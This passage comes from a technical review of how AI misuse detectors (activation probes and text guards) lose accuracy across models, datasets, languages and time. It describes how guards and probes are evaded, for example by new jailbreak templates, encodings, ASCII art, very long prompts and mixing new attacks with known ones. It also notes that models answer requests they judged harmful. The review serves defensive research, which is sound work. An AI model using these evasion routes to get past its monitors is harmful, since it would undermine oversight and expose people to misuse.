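The recipe also included a search for the best layer on each model, and the answers varied. For the four chat models they were:

| Model | Layers | Vector length | Best layer, largest value over the prompt | Best layer, last token in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 896 | 22 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 24 | 1,024 | 22 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 5 | 11 |
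| Gemma-3-1B | 26 | 1,152 | 19 | 15 |

Some of this variation is noise. The search used only 100 prompts, and for Qwen3.5 it chose layer 22 although a simple probe did better at layer 10 in the final test, with an AUROC of 0.987 against 0.964. In three of the families, almost any layer would have worked. On Qwen2.5, however, a probe that used the largest value over the prompt had an AUROC below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20. The relative depth that worked best on Llama, about a third of the way through the model, falls in the middle of that range. When the probe instead read the last token in chat format, it had an AUROC of 0.991 at layer 12 of Qwen2.5. Engineers therefore have to choose the layer again for each combination of model and reading method. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most informative layers vary even between prompts on one model, which is why they have MTK follow a prompt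 through the layers.

A detection method can also give a score that points in the wrong direction on another model. *What Intermediate Layers Know* describes a detector that has no trained weights of its own. At each token of a prompt, it takes the activation vector from an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step early, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities is high when they are spread over many tokens and low when they are concentrated on a few. The score is Kendall's τ, which is +1 if entropy rises at every step through the prompt and −1 if it falls at every step.

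On harmful prompts, entropy tended to fall in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B but rise in Gemma-7B. The researchers used held-out data to choose, separately for each model, whether falling or rising entropy counted as a sign of harm, and got average AUROCs of 0.798, 0.752 and 0.796. An engineer who copied the rule "falling entropy means harm" from Llama to Gemma would get an AUROC of about 0.20, because reversing a score turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. The detector would then usually rate harmless prompts as more suspicious than harmful ones. Moving to the last layer would lower the AUROC only slightly on Qwen3, to 0.743, but would lower it to 0.458 on Gemma.

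The study tested only one model per family, so we can't tell whether the reversal is common to all Gemma models. The signal also may not track harm very closely, since it performed below chance on all three models when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones. The researchers warn that the direction may need to be estimated again after fine-tuning. An operator could detect a complete reversal by testing the rule on a few dozen labelled prompts, but could miss it by copying the rule and checking only for false alarms.

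### Translating one model's activations into another's

Engineers can sometimes move the weights after all, if they first learn how the two models' activations correspond. Take a probe with weights w, built on model A, that is to run on model B. Sadeghi and Becker fit a matrix M and an offset c that estimate A's activations from B's:

h_A ≈ M h_B + c.

Putting this estimate into the old probe gives

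w · h_A ≈ w · (M h_B + c) = (Mᵀw) · h_B + w · c.

The vector Mᵀw therefore works as a set of weights for B, and it has the right length even if the two models differ in width. Fitting M requires running the same texts through both models, but the texts don't need labels. Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 texts made from Wikipedia sentences.

When probes for truthfulness and for sentiment were moved between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, in every direction, they kept 81% to 91% of the AUROC above chance (0.5) that the new model's own probes achieved. For example, if the new model's own probe scores 0.97, a moved probe that keeps 85% scores 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.47, or about 0.90.

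These percentages make the method look better than it is because the models' own probes score close to perfect. The moved probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation between positive and negative scores (d′). If the scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 would catch about 63% of positive examples at an FPR of 1%, while a moved probe would catch only 28% to 41%.

The map explained 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on new Wikipedia text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. It may do worse still on harmful prompts, because jailbreaks use odd formats and encodings that make them even less like Wikipedia text. A map fitted on ordinary chat traffic might do better, but Sadeghi and Becker didn't try one.

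The test closest to misuse is in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies attacks that plant harmful entries in an AI agent's long-term memory. It moved a probe for these attacks from Qwen-3.5-9B to Qwen-3.6-35B after aligning the two models' activations with a rotation. The moved probe had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the larger model's own probe. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found mixed results with much smaller models. Probes moved from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets, but not on those about programming code and human languages. Retraining the probes fixed the problem on both.

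Retraining a safety detector is usually better than translating it, because most labels describe the prompts and still apply when the model changes. An engineer who still has the old labelled prompts can run them through the new model and fit new detector weights. Llorente-Saguer's simplest probe stopped improving after about 50 examples per class. Translation is useful mainly when the labelled prompts are no longer available. However, a detector trained to recognise successful jailbreaks needs new labels in either case, because whether a jailbreak succeeds depends on the model.

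Translation works because separately trained models organise text in partly similar ways, and this similarity also helps attackers. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured the similarity in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* by checking whether prompts that are close together in one model are also close together in another. Shuffling or rotating the entries of a model's internal vectors doesn't affect this measure. When two of the 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was a good predictor of its success on the other. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts made the two more similar, and jailbreaks built on the imitator then worked better on the original. Detectors on similar models may therefore share blind spots too, though the study didn't include any detectors.

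### Larger models

Size alone doesn't seem to break a recipe. Llorente-Saguer fitted simple probes to four sizes of Qwen3.5 chat model, with these results:

| Parameters | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 0.987 | 82.1% |
| 2 billion | 0.993 | 87.0% |
| 4 billion | 0.994 | 90.7% |
| 9 billion | 0.995 | 89.3% |

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar trend in how well a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. Probes extracted a stronger signal from larger models in the Phi-3, Llama-3.1, Gemma-3 and GPT-OSS families. The best layers were in the early to middle part of each model, earlier than the best layers for the entropy signal, so a depth that works well for detecting one property may work poorly for another.

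*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* tries to forecast a probe's accuracy before anyone builds it. It fits the probe's error as a function of model size and the number of labelled examples, using a family's smaller models, then records a prediction for each larger model before measuring the error there. Such a forecast could help a developer judge whether a larger model or more labels would reduce errors more cheaply. It applies to a new probe trained on the larger model, and doesn't let the developer reuse a smaller model's probe there. *PRISM* (2026), which transfers directions for changing a model's behaviour, likewise has to learn a map between a small model and a larger one in the same family because their coordinates differ.

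Text guards are themselves language models, and a larger one isn't necessarily better. On Llorente-Saguer's prompts, at a false positive rate of 1%, WildGuard (7 billion parameters) caught 99.6% of harmful requests, while ShieldGemma (9 billion) caught 30.4%. Different developers trained the two guards on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that size can matter less than other choices.

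### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning models

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, whereas in a dense model every token passes through all the weights. The experts' outputs go into the same kind of activation vector as in a dense model, so an ordinary probe can still read it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* found that mixtures behave like somewhat smaller dense models on the task of telling true statements from false ones, but it didn't make this comparison for harmful prompts.

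The router in a mixture-of-experts model provides a signal that dense models don't have, but the signal looks weak. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, compared which experts Mixtral 8x7B uses for harmful and harmless prompts. Most experts were used for both, a few were used clearly more for one, and the differences varied by layer. Mixtral dates from 2023 and has only eight experts per layer, so models with many more experts might show a clearer difference in how they route harmful and harmless prompts.

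For reasoning models, the main evidence is Tsatsos's result on distilled models, but those probes read only the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result therefore doesn't cover requests that look innocent at first and whose real aim becomes clear only several thousand tokens into the reasoning. The result also comes from successors that share a base model with the original. The entropy study didn't test reasoning models or larger models, and it notes that its signal might behave differently in both cases.

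## Do detectors recognise harm, or the wording of their test sets?

A detector can score well without recognising harm if the harmful and harmless examples in its data differ in some way that is easier to detect. Researchers usually take the two classes from different datasets, such as AdvBench for harmful requests and Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, for harmless ones. Such datasets also differ in vocabulary, phrasing, length and format. Jailbreaks add another difference, because the same template can appear in thousands of prompts. A detector that learns any of these cues will pass a test built from the same datasets, much as some malware detectors scored well by learning to tell the age of an app. The cue can stop working when the prompts change, even if the language model stays the same.

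### Harmless requests in harmful phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe read the last token's activations at the last layer and learned from one harmful and one harmless dataset. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, the probes classified more than 98% correctly. On other datasets they did far worse. The table shows the accuracy of two probes for Llama-3.1-8B, both with Alpaca as the harmless class:

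| Harmful training data | Same two datasets | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

When every prompt in a dataset is harmful, accuracy is the same as the true positive rate (TPR). Across the seven models, the probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench. The probes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught less than those for the 8-billion one. These figures depend on the probes' default threshold, and the paper gives no AUROC, so some of the missed prompts may have scored higher than most harmless ones.

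To see how much the activations contributed, Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers that only count words and short word sequences. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. A probe's near-perfect score on such a test therefore isn't evidence that it recognises anything beyond the words. Wang and colleagues didn't test the classifiers on the new datasets, so we can't tell whether they would have done better or worse there than the probes.

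A further experiment changed the meaning of harmful prompts but kept their form. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the share flagged fell to between 0% and 17%, so the probes had evidently learned the phrasing. They had also learned alarming words, and flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as the one about killing a Python process.

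This is a severe test because the altered prompts closely copy harmful prompts like those in the training data, and the probes had no harmless examples phrased that way. Training does not discourage a classifier from using a cue that always predicts the correct label. The results therefore show what probes learn from convenient data, and they might learn much more from better data. When asked directly, three of the models could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, classifying at least 96.5% correctly in each of four datasets, although these were well-known collections with fairly obvious cases.

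### Holding out whole datasets

More varied training data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Fomin trained each probe on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out.

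| Model | AUROC, random splits | AUROC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench without training on either, more than any of Wang and colleagues' probes. But it flagged 17.4% of ordinary business emails from the energy company Enron. When other Enron emails were in the training data, it misclassified only 0.8% of the test emails. Which prompts the probes missed also varied by model. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

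Shortcuts are one likely reason for the gap. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can often classify a prompt correctly just by recognising its source. A separate classifier identified the source from the Llama activations 89.1% of the time. But Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the whole gap, because removing 14 features identified as shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. Holding out a dataset can also remove a whole kind of attack from training, which makes the test harder even for a detector that uses no shortcuts. The AUROC also pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may differ.

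### What probes add to the words

A fairer way to judge a probe is to compare it with a text-only classifier on prompts whose wording doesn't reveal whether they are harmful. Tsatsos did this on XSTest for the four base-model probes from the transfer study. The best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728. The probes' AUCs were 0.15 to 0.20 higher.

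Tsatsos then took the XSTest-trained probes to OR-Bench, using 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are harmless and 655 toxic ones. The text-only classifier fell to 0.640, but most of the probes fell further, and their lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20:

| Base model | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged | Toxic prompts caught at the XSTest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
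| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% | 34% |

The fourth column uses each probe's default threshold, at which the probes flagged at most 3% of 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions. An operator who checked false alarms only on everyday requests would therefore have thought the probes excellent. OR-Bench's labels come from automatic moderation, and some of its "harmless" prompts may be debatable, but mislabelling would have to be very common to explain this many false alarms on OR-Bench.

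For the last column, Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. At that threshold, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, which generally received lower scores. Part of this drop may have occurred because the probes had also been trained on all 450 XSTest prompts. Classifiers tend to give their training examples unusually confident scores, which would push the threshold too high.

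Results on the two test sets suggest that probes detect something beyond individual words, since no simple text classifier performed nearly as well on XSTest. But much of what the probes detect seems to be whether a request sounds harmful.

### Guards that detect the jailbreak template

Text guards can also take shortcuts. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested five specialised guards and several general chat models in January and February 2025 for *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. They told each chat model to answer 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The test set, BELLS, contained 330 direct harmful questions, 330 harmless ones and more than 5,000 prompts that put questions into jailbreaks.

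| System | Direct harmful questions caught | Harmful questions in jailbreaks caught | Direct harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| NeMo (using GPT-3.5) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |

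LLM Guard and Prompt Guard missed all 30 direct questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They caught many similar questions inside jailbreaks, but also often flagged harmless questions inside jailbreaks and failed on simple encodings such as Base64. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that these guards match surface patterns. GPT-4 had a small advantage because it helped to label the prompts. The headings of the two detection columns in their summary table are swapped, as the paper's results for individual kinds of harm show.

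The two guards were designed to find jailbreaks and prompt injections, so an operator could use one of them and rely on the model to refuse harmful questions asked directly. That is risky because models don't always refuse what they can recognise as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the questions that it classified as harmful when asked to judge them, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

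Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, repeated the exercise with 33 newer systems. They put 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests into the same kinds of jailbreak, so a detector that reads only the wrapping would flag both groups equally often. Two of the specialised detectors did almost exactly that:

| Detector | Harmful requests in jailbreaks flagged | Harmless requests in jailbreaks flagged |
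|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 55.7% | 56.6% |
| PIGuard | 53.5% | 52.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 85.7% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 4.4% |

Some operators may not mind the false alarms, because few ordinary users put a cooking question into a jailbreak template, and someone who does is probably testing the defences. The larger weakness is that a guard relying on familiar templates may miss harmful requests when attackers invent a new template. General models also miss some attacks. When requests were written entirely in ASCII art (large letters made of keyboard characters), 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half of the harmful ones.

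### How newer guards do on direct requests

The newest specialised guards now catch most plainly harmful questions. On 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless direct requests, Waibl and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. It caught 82.3% if its "controversial" label isn't counted as harmful. GPT-5.2 caught 89.5%, Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4%, and Google's small ShieldGemma-2B caught only 18.3%. On the jailbreaks, general models beat dedicated jailbreak detectors, but the team didn't run Qwen3Guard on that set, and the best moderation guards might do better.

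*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) seems to contradict this good result. Young tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, while the accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by just 6.5 points. Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts.

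The guard may have memorised the public prompts, but Young's new prompts also differ from them in other ways. The public set includes about 500 ordinary conversations, which are easy to pass as harmless, while only ten of the new prompts are harmless. Many of the new prompts also present the request as academic research or company business. Qwen3Guard did well on hundreds of other new prompts, written by Waibl and colleagues, in which the harm was unmistakable. Young's result is therefore better evidence that the guard misses harm in professionally framed requests than that it had memorised the public prompts.

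### Do text guards escape the problem of changing models?

A text guard that reads only prompts can't go stale the way a probe can, since its scores don't depend on the model it protects. Its accuracy can still fall, because a new model changes the text the guard has to judge.

One such change is the style of the answers. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 95.8% of the harmful answers in *BELLS-O*, but a single Mistral-based model wrote all of those answers and a model derived from Llama 2 rephrased them, so the score is weak evidence of how well it would catch harmful answers from newer models. A test on prompts hints that style matters. In a first run on direct requests, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, far ahead of the other detectors. An uncensored Mistral model had written 380 of the harmful prompts. After a different model paraphrased these, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other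 detector's score changed much. Waibl and colleagues think the small model had been picking up traces of its own family's style. This was only one detector, but the drop amounts to about 33 prompts, or 9% of those rewritten.

Visible reasoning is a bigger change. *TRACE* (2026) points out that most safety benchmarks label only prompts or final answers, so it is largely unknown how well guards find harmful content in the reasoning between them. A model may reason through a dangerous procedure and then politely refuse. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) gives an example with images where reassuring statements in the answer mislead a guard that reads only the question and answer. Some developers have started to test guards on reasoning. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, for example, includes reasoning from existing models in its test data.

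Many newer systems also look up documents and add them to the user's question, which gives the guard more text to classify. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding such documents changed 3% to 24% of guards' verdicts on prompts, mostly from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the guards on prompts but the most stable of three Llama Guard versions on answers, so a good result on one doesn't carry over to the other.

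A guard's performance across languages is harder to predict. A new model may attract users who write in languages that were rare in the guard's training data. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard trained on 13 languages, chosen to represent groups of similar ones, and meant to cover 100. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were easier to jailbreak in English than in languages with little training data, which means the rarest languages do not always cause the most trouble. That study measured the models' own refusals, and guards may behave differently, so an operator has to test each language that matters.

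Difficult subject matter could become the most serious limit on detectors. A guard with 8 billion parameters may have to judge an answer on chemistry or computer security from a far more capable model. The *BELLS-O* collections can't show whether it would succeed, because they contain only obvious cases and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were technically correct. An operator could replace the guard with a stronger model, but that is another model change and doesn't always help. Averaged over four sets of jailbreaks, GPT-5.4 caught fewer attacks than GPT-5.2 (86.4% against 90.5%), though it also raised fewer false alarms (12.5% against 15.9%).

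## How quickly does a fixed detector lose accuracy as jailbreaks and uses change?

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a text guard on one month of prompts from early 2023 and then left it unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Android malware detectors lose accuracy faster. A change in how people use a model can reduce a detector's accuracy far more, and all at once. Kramár and colleagues found that a simple probe on Google's Gemini missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts.

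### Ten months of dated prompts

The harmless prompts in *JailbreaksOverTime* are 19,650 real user messages from WildChat, sent between February and December 2023. Some WildChat users were attempting jailbreaks, so the researchers had the open model Mistral answer every message, ran the answers through OpenAI's moderation tool, and read the roughly 1,200 messages whose answers it flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks and relabelled them.

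However, 3,000 of the roughly 3,900 jailbreaks come from a simulation of what attackers might have sent. In 2023, a website called JailbreakChat listed universal jailbreaks, reusable texts that work with many harmful requests, and visitors voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site, found 76 usable jailbreaks, and drew ten a day at random. About half the draws favoured the jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate novices. The rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users.

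Another 900 or so came from JailbreakHub, a collection gathered from forums such as Reddit and Discord. Its labels were too unreliable to use directly, because many prompts labelled as jailbreaks worked only for one story or contained no jailbreak. The researchers sorted 2,674 of these prompts with keyword searches and by hand, and kept about a third. They then added a different harmful request to almost every jailbreak, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the requests.

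Training on the first month and testing on later ones follows the malware field's rule that training data must be older than test data. But two features of the test probably make the decay look slower than it was. First, the 3,000 prompts use only 76 jailbreaks, so most weeks repeat jailbreaks from earlier weeks, and a popular jailbreak keeps its votes long after its peak. Second, the guard was fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B, which Meta released in September 2024, after the last test prompt. The jailbreaks were on public websites, so Llama's original training text may well have included them.

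The guard's results over all the months after the first were:

| Detector | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Retraining the detector on its own labels therefore cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, with no human labelling after the first month. The frozen detector's figures have a margin of error of two percentage points. Its monthly figures are even less certain because, if the harmless prompts are spread evenly, each month contains only about 2,000 of them, and a false positive rate of 0.1% allows just two false alarms.

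### Why self-training worked, and when it makes things worse

In self-training, the current detector labels each week's prompts, and the next version trains on those labels as if they were correct. This works if attacks change gradually. The detector still labels a slightly altered jailbreak as harmful, so the next version learns the alteration and can then recognise a jailbreak that has changed a little more.

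It stops working if the labels are poor. *JailbreaksOverTime* includes several less favourable set-ups, with these TPRs at an FPR of 1%:

| Detector | Frozen | Retrained on human labels | Retrained on its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, one month of initial data, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| The same with one week of initial data | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| One week of initial data, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 96.7% |
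| TinyLlama, one month of initial data, weekly retraining | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B with only a final classifier trained, one month of initial data, weekly retraining | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

Self-training did worse than leaving the detector alone in three of the five rows, including the last, which is the design most like an activation probe. The differences are a point or two from single runs, so some may be noise. But training on human labels brought every version to at least 99.7%, so the weakness is in the labels the detectors gave themselves.

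Another experiment supports this. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector only on the half of the prompts it was least confident about, its TPR was 97.8%, slightly below that of the frozen detector. Kan and colleagues had found that retraining malware detectors on the least certain examples was efficient, but in their study an analyst supplied the correct labels. When a detector labels its own training data, these are the examples it is most likely to label wrongly.

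A sudden change in attacks is more dangerous. If a self-trained detector scores a new kind of jailbreak as harmless, that jailbreak enters its training data as a harmless example, and the next version may be even more likely to let it through. Piet and colleagues tested their self-trained detector on two automated attacks that were absent from the ten months of data, GCG and AutoDAN. It caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. They didn't retrain it on its mistakes, so we don't know how much worse it would have become. They also assume that attackers don't know about the detector, so their results don't cover attackers who deliberately send prompts to corrupt its training.

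### Judging a jailbreak by its effect

Piet and colleagues built another detector for such cases, called active monitoring. It relies on the fact that a universal jailbreak, however worded, makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

The method runs only when OpenAI's moderation tool flags the model's answer as harmful. GPT-4o-mini then separates the user's actual request from the text around it. The system inserts ten known harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, into that surrounding text one at a time and sends the resulting prompts to Mistral-7B. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

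Counting types of harm instead of harmful answers prevents a high score when Mistral ignores the substituted request. For example, Mistral may simply continue a long violent story. All ten answers may then be harmful, but they will all be violent, so the count is one. If the surrounding text has no effect, Mistral refuses and the count is near zero.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer. It missed 18.5% of all attempted jailbreaks because it never examines failed attempts. It was therefore less accurate than the self-trained detector on the 2023 data, but much better on the unfamiliar attacks. Among prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught 79% of those using GCG and 51% of those using AutoDAN, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%.

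Active monitoring needs no training on jailbreaks, and its accuracy stayed constant over the ten months. It is still vulnerable to changes in models, because it tests suspected jailbreaks on Mistral and could miss one that works only on the model it is meant to protect. It also acts after the model has answered, so it is probably best used to find new attacks for training a faster detector.

### Detecting an unfamiliar source of attacks

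Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for new attacks by testing whether any known attack method, used on the same model, could have produced a given sequence of attack prompts. Their detector, Persist-3, has a mathematical guarantee.

Persist-3 stores the protected model's activations for examples of each known method. When a prompt arrives, it measures how far the prompt's activations are from the centre of each method's examples, taking their spread into account. For method k with n stored examples, it computes

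p = (1 + number of stored examples at least as far from the centre) / (n + 1).

Suppose there are 99 stored examples and four are at least as far out as the new prompt. Then p is 5/100, or 0.05, which makes method k an unlikely source. The detector converts this to −ln p, here 3.0, and averages the values for the last ten prompts. Prompts from method k average about 1. Persist-3 raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold (2.556 in the main experiment) for every known method, three times in a row. A switch from one known method to another shouldn't cause a lasting alarm, because the last ten prompts soon all come from the new method, and its average is then about 1.

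The guarantee limits false alarms. If the last twelve prompts are independent draws from one known method, the probability of an alarm at that moment is at most

exp(−22 × (τ − μ)² / (ln(n + 1))²),

where τ is the threshold and μ is the average evidence against the true method. With 99 stored examples, a μ of 1 and the threshold above, this is about 8%. That is a weak promise for a detector that makes a decision after every prompt. In practice Persist-3 did far better, with no false alarms in 1,835 test sequences of 1,000 prompts each.

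A companion result is that detection becomes almost certain as the averaging window grows, but only if the new attack's average evidence is above the threshold for every known method. An attack whose activations resemble those of a known method can escape detection however long the window is. Qian and colleagues tested eleven methods, treating each in turn as unknown, on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Persist-3 detected the unknown method in 45.8% of sequences. SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole sequence, detected it in 64.8% but has no such guarantee.

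An attacker can also make new attacks harder to detect by mixing them with familiar ones. When the two alternated every three prompts, Persist-3 detected only 8% of the stretches of new attacks, though it detected at least one stretch in 61% of sequences.

The guarantee doesn't cover harmless traffic, because every prompt in the sequences is an attack. An operator would first have to separate the attacks from ordinary conversations, and a detector that is failing on new attacks may not be able to do that. The guarantee also doesn't cover a change of model, because the stored activations come from one model.

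Qian and colleagues also added their method to existing detectors protecting Llama-2-7B. MTK alone blocked 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded, and adding Persist-3 raised this to 47.1%. For Meta's Prompt Guard 2, the share rose from 30.4% to 37.4%. These gains depend on the assumptions that the operator sends every later prompt to a stricter review after an alarm, and that the review always prevents the harmful answer. In a real service, that review would also delay harmless users whose prompts were in the same stream.

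### When ordinary prompts become much longer

To study changes in use, Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks in short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on long prompts. The training prompts that contained such requests had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the test, the researchers surrounded requests with code until the prompts approached Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

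The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose the 90 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 180 tokens, the average is 4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but the weights must still add up to 1, so hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens can outweigh the few suspicious ones.

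An obvious repair is to use the highest score instead of the average. But a longer prompt also gives harmless tokens more chances to produce one very high score. The results show both problems:

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
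| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Highest single tokens, after attention training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |

The probes in the third and fourth rows caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged far too many harmless prompts. They also flagged at least 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

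The probe takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest one. The ten-token window is a compromise that lets a short harmful passage stand out but usually keeps a single odd token from doing so. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for a million tokens take up so much memory.

Neither repair solved the other problems. Both probes missed more than a quarter of the attacks that became harmful over several turns, although the training data included such conversations. They also missed more than a third of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. Using a language model as the detector does not necessarily solve the problem of length either. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of the long attacks, and the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.4%.

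The long prompts were artificial, so real documents might give different numbers. Still, the failure of averaging follows from arithmetic, and it can appear the same day a developer releases a model that accepts much longer prompts, because users can start sending them immediately.

### Old attacks on newer models

Attacks change partly because developers train their models to resist known attacks. A test set collected over ten months therefore contains more and more prompts that no longer work, and catching them still counts toward a detector's score.

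The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests how quickly jailbreaks can change. The institute had experts try to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. They broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known jailbreak. The second took them more than seven hours, and they had to invent a new jailbreak. A test set built from public attacks on the first system would not have contained the one that broke the second.

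Jailbreak prompts that get no harmful answer can also inflate a detector's count of misses. In the 2023 data, these prompts made up 43% of the jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues' self-trained detector missed, even though Mistral, the model that answered them, is easy to jailbreak.

The institute's figures measure whole systems, which may include separate detectors, so they don't isolate the model's own resistance. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, calls the time needed to break a system a rough measure and attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in defences, including such detectors. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

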